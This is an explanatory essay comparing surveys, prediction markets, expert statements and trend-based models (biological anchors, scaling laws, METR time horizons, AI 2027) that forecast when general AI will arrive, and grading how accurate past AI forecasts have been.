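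Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to answer in 2023, and those who answered expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented in the fourth survey, because their employers now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found those in universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the leading laboratories. Including more company staff might therefore have made the median forecast earlier.

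However, Sarma and colleagues point out that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it. They add that knowing AI well isn't the same as having a record of forecasting general AI correctly, which no one can have yet.

A small poll from October 2026 gives much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews asked 103 people who had written AI papers when AGI would exist. AGI here means a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median answer falls around 2029 to 2031.

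Of the same respondents, 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough and 66% said it already existed or would within five years, so at least 18% must have said both. Those in this group who expected AGI soon were in effect predicting when someone would have a new idea, which Armstrong and Sotala thought nobody knew how to do.

The poll's dates are probably early partly because of the looser definition and partly because of the progress respondents had seen since 2024. The poll had 103 respondents and no published response rate, so the dates may also reflect who chose to answer.

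### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI, using the demanding definition given earlier. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and a median year of 2050 if that happened. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

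The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for this result gives the year 2050 without the condition. Allowing for the 80%, the superforecasters' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2047, three years earlier than the experts' figures do.

These dates are hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts surveys. The panel's AGI excludes physical work and may cost up to five times as much as a person, so in those respects it should arrive before HLMI. Yet the panel's median years were 2047 and 2050, while AI Impacts' respondents, asked more than a year earlier, put HLMI in 2042. Requiring a majority of the panel to agree could add a few years. Otherwise the two groups seem to disagree about AI itself, and the panel's economists and policy researchers may be more cautious than people who build AI systems. The panel's dates are still about fifty years earlier than those for full automation of labour.

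The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale with levels for electricity (a technology of the century), agriculture (of the millennium) and the rise of humans (of the epoch). On average, experts gave a 35% chance to the electricity level, 24% to the agriculture level and 11% to the rise-of-humans level. Their answers about AGI imply about a 20% chance that it exists by 2039. Many of them apparently think that a machine better than most professionals at every desk job could exist for a while without changing the world as much as the rise of humans did.

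### A question about opinion reported as a probability

The institute has had trouble with a question before. In an early round, it gave the panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description fitted best. It then reported these predicted shares as if they were the panel's probabilities for each scenario.

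The share of panellists expected to call progress rapid can be very different from the probability that it will be rapid. Suppose one panellist is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. She answers 25% for rapid. Another panellist thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and that otherwise no one will. He also answers 25%, but only his answer is a probability of rapid progress. The data don't distinguish between the two answers.

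Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the mistake, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, published a full analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and the announcement post. The AGI question from 2026 is better designed because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The answer is an actual probability, though one about the panel's opinion.

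### Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. It combines its users' forecasts into a community median, giving more weight to recent ones. It has two long-running questions about general AI, each with a list of tests that a single system has to pass.

For "weakly general AI", the system has to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition
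- get 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to see what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The question about the "first general AI system" has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, with judges who are trying to expose the machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions when connected to suitable robotic equipment, average 90% in a broad academic exam with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

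As of 26 July 2026, the latest date available, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the harder question, each from more than 1,700 forecasters. In early 2025 the medians were around 2027 and 2031, so both have moved later during a period of fast progress in AI.

This is less of a reversal than it looks, because the harder question's median was about six years away in both March 2025 and July 2026. While an event hasn't happened, forecasters have to drop the dates that have passed, and the median of the remaining dates moves later unless good news offsets it. Someone who thought general AI had the same chance of arriving every year would always put the median the same number of years away. The forecasters had expected a good deal of progress, and what they saw was apparently not enough to bring the date any closer.

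The criteria also affect the dates in ways that have little to do with intelligence. Language models can already handle some of the tests for weakly general AI, but the question stays open until one system passes all of them and somebody reports it. One test is a 1984 video game, which few laboratories have a reason to work on. The forecast date could therefore be later than the date when AI is first able to pass. A system could also pass every test on either list and still be unable to do most people's jobs, so neither date is a forecast of HLMI.

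### Company heads and well-known researchers

According to Portfolio, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The company heads are not all predicting the same thing, and some are not making a prediction.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer. A company could run millions of copies of it. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that powerful AI might be as little as one or two years away but could also take considerably longer. He gave no probability, so no arrival date could prove the statement wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he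 wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry".

Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but might completely fail. OpenAI repeated the date in September 2026. The date is a target, and people choose targets partly to motivate their staff. An automated AI researcher is also narrower than general AI, because it could do AI research as well as OpenAI's scientists and still be bad at law or nursing. OpenAI hopes, however, that such a machine would speed up everything else.

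Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has the clearest forecast of the three. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he repeated his estimate of a 50% chance of general AI by the end of the decade, which puts his median at about 2030. He defines general AI as having all the cognitive abilities that people have. He has often said that these include the creativity to come up with a theory like general relativity, not just the ability to solve problems that others have posed. In this respect, his definition is more demanding than Amodei's definition of powerful AI.

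All three run companies that need investors, and predicting that general AI will arrive soon helps them raise money. They also see unreleased models. An outsider can't easily tell how much of their confidence comes from the need to raise money and how much from what they have seen.

Among the sceptics, Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He was using an early OpenAI definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He thought AI agents could not yet be used like employees, partly because they could not keep learning from experience.

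Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, thinks large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, the French site Alliancy reported in September 2026. He favours systems that learn a model of the physical world, largely from video. In October 2024 he said that getting his own approach to work would take years, "if not a decade", which is still fairly soon. If another approach works that quickly, he could be right about language models and Hassabis could be right about the timing.

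Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also doubts that language models are enough. He has bet Miles Brundage that AI will manage fewer than eight of the ten tasks on their list by the end of 2027. When Huang and Brockman suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus disputed it, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. His bet is the easiest of these positions to check, because it has a deadline, a list of tasks and judges, but it is weak evidence of what he expects after 2027.

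Karpathy and LeCun are sceptics compared with the heads of AI companies, but they expect general AI sooner than the average published researcher does. Karpathy's decade ends in 2035, and the longer of LeCun's two periods ends at about the same time. Both dates are earlier than the median in every AI Impacts survey and earlier than both of the Forecasting Research Institute's medians. However, their definitions of general AI are also less strict than HLMI.

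### The dates side by side

The last column gives a median year unless it states otherwise.

| Source | What has to exist | Date asked or stated | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 survey of researchers | Machines that beat the median paid human at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Late 2019 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts' fourth survey, HLMI | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | December 2024 | 2042 |
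| AI Impacts' fourth survey, FAOL | The ability to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, as judged by most of the panel | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 (80% likely) |
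| Cybernews poll | A system as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | October 2026 | About 2029–2031 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system that passes four tests of language, mathematics and game-playing | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system that passes four harder tests, including robotic assembly | July 2026 | October 2032 |
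| Dario Amodei | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | January 2026 | Possibly 2027–2028; no probability given |
| Sam Altman | An automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 (a target) |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | January 2026 | About 2030 |
| Yann LeCun | Human-level AI, not based on language models | October 2024 | Years, perhaps a decade |
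| Andrej Karpathy | AI that does any economically valuable task as well as a person | October 2025 | About 2035 (no probability given) |
| Gary Marcus | AI that manages eight of ten listed tasks | Bet on the end of 2027 | Not by then |

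## How do forecasters turn trends into a date?

Most of the dates above are judgments, and few of the people who gave them published how they reached them. Other forecasters calculate a date. They pick something that has grown steadily, such as computing power, estimate how much of it general AI would need, and work out when growth will reach that level. The growth rate usually comes from data, but the amount needed is largely a judgment.

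### Comparing computers with the brain

In 1998 Hans Moravec estimated that matching the image processing in a human retina takes about a billion computer instructions a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected affordable computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil made a similar comparison but estimated about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Both men estimated the computing power needed to run a mind and left out the work of producing the program.

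Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to include that work in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Today's AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts a network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to fit a huge set of examples. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a lower bar than HLMI, because AI could have that effect while people still did some tasks better.

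She counted computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the system performs to process as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples a network of that size needs, as estimated from experiments on smaller networks.

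H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a program that predicts the next word, but it might take months for one that learns to run a company. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. If H is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times as much compute.

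She considered six ways of using biology to estimate the total, her "anchors". Epoch AI summarizes them:

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with H up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network as powerful as the brain, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
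| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

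Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She compared these projections with the anchors and estimated an 8% chance that developers could afford enough computation by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

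Cotra's model uses measurements of chip prices and the past efficiency of algorithms, but the weights, H, and the assumption that enough computation would produce transformative AI are judgments. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the next few years, when data or regulation might hold AI back, and too low for the late 21st century, because someone might have found a cheaper method by then.

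### What was wrong with the inputs

Some of the inputs can already be checked, although it is too early to score the median of 2052. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Effective computation, which combines more computation with better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, while her assumptions implied 3.6-fold.

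A simplified calculation shows how much that matters. Getting from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor takes 11.5 factors of ten. Steady growth of 3.6 times a year would take about 21 years and reach it in 2041, while growth of 10.7 times a year would take 11 years and reach it in 2031. (Cotra's own date was later partly because she expected growth to slow.)

Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on a study of programs that classify images. The computation those programs needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this to about 30% because she expected progress on a transformative system to be harder. The study's rate was already too low, and her adjustment made the error worse. She had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

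Most critics at the time focused on the anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviewed the objections of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who rejected the whole method. He thought the brain's computation was a poor guide to what AI would need, and that a new kind of AI would probably make the calculation irrelevant before 2050. Nothing has replaced deep learning so far, but his expectation of an earlier date looks more accurate than Cotra's median. The anchors mattered less than the critics expected. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out.

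Cotra revised her forecast two years later. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative, since it could help build the rest, and that such a system might need only short-horizon training. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, equal to about eight years of falling prices at the rate she assumed.

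### Replacing the brain with scaling laws

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that Cotra's anchors gave computation requirements spanning more than 20 factors of ten and couldn't be tested against earlier milestones. Their alternative, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, estimates how much computation it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert can't distinguish from a human expert's. They argue that if a model could write whole scientific papers that passed this test, it could probably do the science.

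The method relies on a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that relates a model's errors to its size and training data:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The difference L − E, called d, measures how much evidence each token gives that a machine wrote the text.

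Starting undecided, an ideal judge who wants to be 90% sure needs about 1.76 / d tokens on average. People need more, because they miss most of the statistical clues. In a poll of its own staff, Epoch AI put the median slowdown at 53 times. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, so a model that could keep a human judge guessing for a whole paper would need

d = 53 × 1.76 / 5,600 ≈ 0.017

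With Epoch AI's values for A and B, the cheapest way to reach that takes about 10³¹ FLOP.

This method is extremely sensitive to the polled number, although it looks more precise than Cotra's. Halving d takes about 90 times as much computation. The middle 70% of Epoch AI's distribution for the slowdown runs from about 10 to 290, and going from one end to the other changes the computation required by a factor of more than a billion. The formula comes from experiments, but the answer also depends on how well people would do in a test that nobody has run properly.

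*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) points out that the method gives an upper limit on the computation needed if scaling laws continue to hold. The method doesn't directly give a date. AI could do a job well without imitating people, as Go programs do. Epoch AI allowed for this by using another judgment to reduce the requirement. Its rule reduces 10³¹ FLOP to about 2 × 10²⁹.

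Epoch AI then added trends in spending, chips and algorithms to get a date. The median was 2036 in 2023 and is 2029 in the current version, which gives a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The main changes were faster growth in spending and faster progress in algorithms. Epoch AI says it assumes spending growth of 146% to 246% a year, but gives the historical range as only 26% to 151%. It may have confused multiplying by 1.46 with growing by 146%. If the model used the higher growth rates, its median is too early based on Epoch AI's own evidence.

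### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The second kind of model skips computation and extrapolates what AI can do. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known measure in 2025. It collected about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on them (for some of the longest it estimated the time). It then ran each AI system on the tasks several times and fitted a curve to the results:

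chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It may finish them much faster itself. (This is different from Cotra's horizon, which concerns how a system learns.)

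On METR's tasks, horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which gives a simple formula:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(target / present horizon)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If the target is a working month of 167 hours, the horizon has to double 3.8 times (log₂(167 / 12)).

| Doubling time | Basis | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
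| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Several later estimates | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | 24 months | February 2028 |

Forecasters use measurements for the horizon and the doubling time, but they rely on judgment to choose the target and to conclude that reaching it would mean something for general AI.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours, then corrected the estimate to about 12. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take 19 months to reach a working month from 6 hours, but only three months from 98 hours. METR has too few long tasks to measure such horizons well, and says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When it tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could say only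 that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. METR therefore can't tell from its current tasks whether the trend has continued up to a working month.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. In METR's first results, the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50%. Making up that difference takes 2.3 more doublings, which would add 7, 9 and 15 months to the waits in the table. If the same curve held at higher success rates, a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of three or four minutes at 99%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in an international review of AI safety that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour. The best 50% horizons at the time were several hours.

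Redwood Research's *My AGI timelines updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used the stricter standard. Assuming a doubling time of 170 days, it estimated that 80% success on month-long tasks was about four years away. It expressed little confidence that the trend would hold that long, because growth in computing power would probably slow towards the end of that period, but AI that could handle such long tasks might improve faster than the trend.

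METR's main trend is weak evidence about work outside software. In 2025, METR compared other tests and found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, although they were also growing fast. Even if AI could do software tasks that take people a month, we wouldn't know when it could do tasks that long in an office, let alone in a hospital ward or on a building site.

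Even in software, METR's tasks differ from real work because they are mostly self-contained and a program can usually check the answer. In one small METR study, an AI agent's code passed the automated tests on 38% of tasks, but none of the code that METR reviewed was good enough to use without further work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from Redwood Research, limits its claim to software tasks whose results are easy to check. A single time horizon does not distinguish those tasks from work whose quality only an experienced person can judge.

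The human times can also mislead. METR found that people new to a software project took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. So a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours could take a maintainer, whose job AI is supposed to take over, as little as 40 minutes.

### Letting AI speed up AI research

Both kinds of model above base the pace of progress on the past. Feedback models let the pace increase as AI does more of the research. Suppose a milestone needs 24 more months of progress at today's pace. The wait is 13 months if AI gradually triples the pace by the time the milestone arrives, and between 19 and 20 months if AI raises it by only half. The date therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the research itself.

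In 2023, Tom Davidson added this kind of feedback to Cotra's model, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. In 2025, John Crox replaced the inputs to Davidson's model with newer data from Epoch AI, and the model gave 2030. Correcting the inputs therefore moved the date by 13 years, slightly more than the 10 years from adding the feedback.

The best-known feedback model comes from the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The model behind the scenario forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which can do the programming of an AI company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, one arrives in March 2027. The scenario was one plausible course of events rather than a median forecast,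 and Kokotajlo's own median for AGI at the time was 2028.

Eli Lifland and his colleagues forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive in two ways. In the first, they extended METR's trend to the horizon such a coder would need. In the second, they estimated when AI would master a set of AI research tasks, then added time for what those tasks leave out, such as working on large bodies of code without quick feedback. In both, they then shortened the wait to account for AI speeding up the research.

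The date depends most on three assumptions: how long a horizon is enough, whether each doubling takes less time than the one before, and how much partly automated research speeds up progress. The group took the present horizon and its recent growth from METR's data, but chose these three assumptions largely by judgment.

titotal, who also analysed the Forecasting Research Institute's mistake about probabilities, published a long critique of the model in June 2025. The main target was the assumption of ever-shorter doublings. In one version of the model, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If the first takes a time T, then n doublings take

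10 × T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

which can never exceed 10T. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months, whatever the starting point. A system with a one-hour horizon would reach a working month in about 22 months. One with a horizon of 3.6 seconds, a thousand times shorter, would need only 12 months more, whereas constant four-month doublings would make the difference 40 months. With an equation like this, the assumption about acceleration largely determines the date, and the measured horizon has much less influence than it seems to.

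titotal also argued that the speed-ups from AI research didn't fit past progress, and that many other curves would fit METR's few data points equally well and give very different dates. On this view, the simulations made guesses look more rigorous than they were.

Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended the assumption that each doubling comes faster than the last. He argued that going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks may require more new skills than going from one year to two. He also argued that if AI eventually does everything people can do, however long it takes them, its horizon will have no limit, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The second argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right rate. Lifland added that people have to plan on some date, so they need a forecast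 even if they ignore the model.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that separates writing code from research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. It also accounts for the limited computing power available for experiments, since faster programming doesn't help much if researchers are waiting for chips. The new model's date for full automation of coding is several years later than the old model's, largely because it assumes a smaller speedup from AI that can do only part of the work.

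In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April they estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, and moved their dates earlier. Redwood Research also raised its forecast of AI progress in 2026, because AI had become more useful for AI research than the group had expected.

The longer horizons are real evidence, but forecasters still rely mostly on judgment to get from a long horizon to automated research. The AI Futures Project has guessed that serious self-improvement would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. If horizons double every four months, growing from three weeks to three months would take about eight months. The larger uncertainty is whether the ability to complete tasks of that length would be enough at all.

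### Why trend models give earlier dates than surveys

Sarma and colleagues say that models based on computation now centre on the 2030s, earlier than the surveys of AI researchers. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since transformative AI and automated coding are both easier to reach than HLMI. But Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute found another source. They put forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament into the 2023 version of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, then compared the results with what the participants said when asked directly:

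| Whose inputs | Median year from the model | Chance by 2070 from the model | Chance by 2070 when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2036 | 76% | n/a |
| Tournament experts | 2052 | 65% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 2065 | 53% | 3.75% |

Participants expected spending to grow and algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch AI did, which explains why their inputs gave later dates, but not why the superforecasters' own probability was a fourteenth of the model's. The direct question defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, so some superforecasters may have expected very capable AI without such growth. Most of them must also have doubted that sufficient computation alone would produce transformative AI.

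Models have the advantage that their assumptions are public, so other people can find a mistake and recalculate the date, as happened with Cotra's error about algorithms. Survey respondents seldom show their reasoning, and their answers can change a great deal with the question. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050, according to Hadshar. In a later survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a definition that required AI either to replace human labour fully or to transform the economy as profoundly. Respondents may also underestimate exponential growth.

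The argument for surveys is that respondents can allow for factors the trend models leave out. Robotics, regulation, missing data and work that is hard to check could all delay general AI, and few of the omitted factors would bring it forward. Trend models also tend to be built by people who already think the trend matters. Someone who believes AI needs a new idea has no reason to calculate when present methods will have enough computation.

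The trends can't continue at this rate for long either. Epoch AI's model started with a $61 million training run in 2023 and capped spending at between 0.014% and 1.5% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. If spending tripled every year, it would reach the lower cap in 2028 and the upper one in about 2032. After that, progress would have to come from better chips and algorithms, or from AI doing more of the research. This is partly why the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 but adds only 28 percentage points over the next twenty years. Bengio and colleagues think progress before 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

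The models are more useful than surveys for forecasting what they measure, such as computing power over the next few years. Their advantage is much smaller for general AI, because someone still has to judge how much computation would be enough, or how long a task an AI would have to complete. The superforecasters were probably too confident that we wouldn't reach that point by 2070, but no trend in the data shows that they were wrong.

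## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been since 2016?

Most forecasts of general AI cannot be scored yet, but many of the people who made them also answered questions about the next one to ten years, and those answers can be scored. The oldest large set comes from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which researchers gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that they expected 20 of the 32 within ten years.

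The blogger Scott Alexander and Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities both graded the milestones in 2023. The table shows the milestones that Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* counted as reached. A forecast is "too slow" if the event came before the forecast date, and "too fast" if it came after.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | None |
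| Sort images into classes never seen in training | 2020–21 | 2021 | Under a year |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2021 | 2022 | 1 year too fast |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 | 1 year too fast |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2023 | 2023 | None |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2021 | 5 years too slow |
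| Turn a video of a scene into one from a new angle | 2026 | 2021 | 5 years too slow |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too slow |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too slow |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too slow |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too slow |

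The table makes the researchers' forecasts look more conservative than they were, because it lists only milestones reached by 2023, so a milestone expected in 2026 could appear only if it came early. Levermore (2023) provides a fairer test by comparing what the researchers expected within five and a half years with what happened for all 32 milestones. The researchers gave eight milestones at least an even chance, and four of those happened. The four that didn't were beating the best players at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, and folding laundry. Of the 24 milestones given less than an even chance, six happened. Levermore calculated that the researchers expected about nine of the 32 milestones to happen, and ten did.

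Levermore gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), which he calls fairly good. But someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen could have given each one a 31% chance and scored 0.215. The researchers were only slightly better than this at predicting which milestones would happen, though Levermore's method rounds many probabilities down, which probably makes their score a little worse. They were right about the overall pace, since stretching all their waiting times by half would have worsened the score to 0.27, and cutting them by a third would have worsened it to 0.29. Progress was faster than they expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics.

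### Disputed calls

The grades depend on judgment. The question was whether a leading laboratory could do the task within a year if it tried. Outsiders can't see that, so graders mostly check whether anyone has done the task publicly. Levermore marked the essay milestone as unmet in February 2023, while Alexander counted it as met that year. Alexander's first table includes the video and transcription milestones, but a later table in the same article omits both. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought neither the sorting nor the Python milestone had been met. When readers persuaded Levermore to change two of his grades, the Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21.

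The forecast dates also vary with the form of the question. Alexander and Levermore used answers to the fixed-probability question, but Grace and colleagues averaged both forms. By the averaged figures, the median for the essay was 2026, so the most striking of the forecasts Alexander counted as accurate was three years too late.

The two methods differ most for Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol two months before the survey, so the researchers forecast when AI would do something harder, which was to beat the best players after training on only as many games as a person plays, perhaps 50,000. The median forecast was about 2025 by the first method and about 2034 by the second. Neither grader counted this milestone as met.

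The largest known error, a forecast about 25 years too late, became clear after both gradings. In 2016 the median forecast was that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human scored 90.

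### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts repeated the milestone questions in summer 2022, and the answers were much less accurate. Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than the new medians, eight of them so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would be expected to come that early. The lack of late milestones proves nothing, because the earliest new median was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023.

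Some of the milestones had already been reached before the survey. An AI called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents predicted the poker milestone for 2027. They may have thought such questions were a trick. But Alexander points out that ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, met five other milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away.

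He suspects that many respondents chose a waiting time that sounded right for a task of that difficulty, whatever the year. Over the six years between surveys, the typical milestone's forecast date moved three years later. If respondents were choosing dates this way, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because AI happened to achieve the moderately hard tasks within about the standard five to ten years. Such a habit doesn't explain the forecasts for the hardest tasks, though. The forecast date for matching the best Putnam entrants moved 24 years earlier, to 2027, which was only two years too late.

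### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests. Its forecasters predicted the best score that any AI would have on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The first results came in 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
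| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the software | 70.4% | 66.6% |

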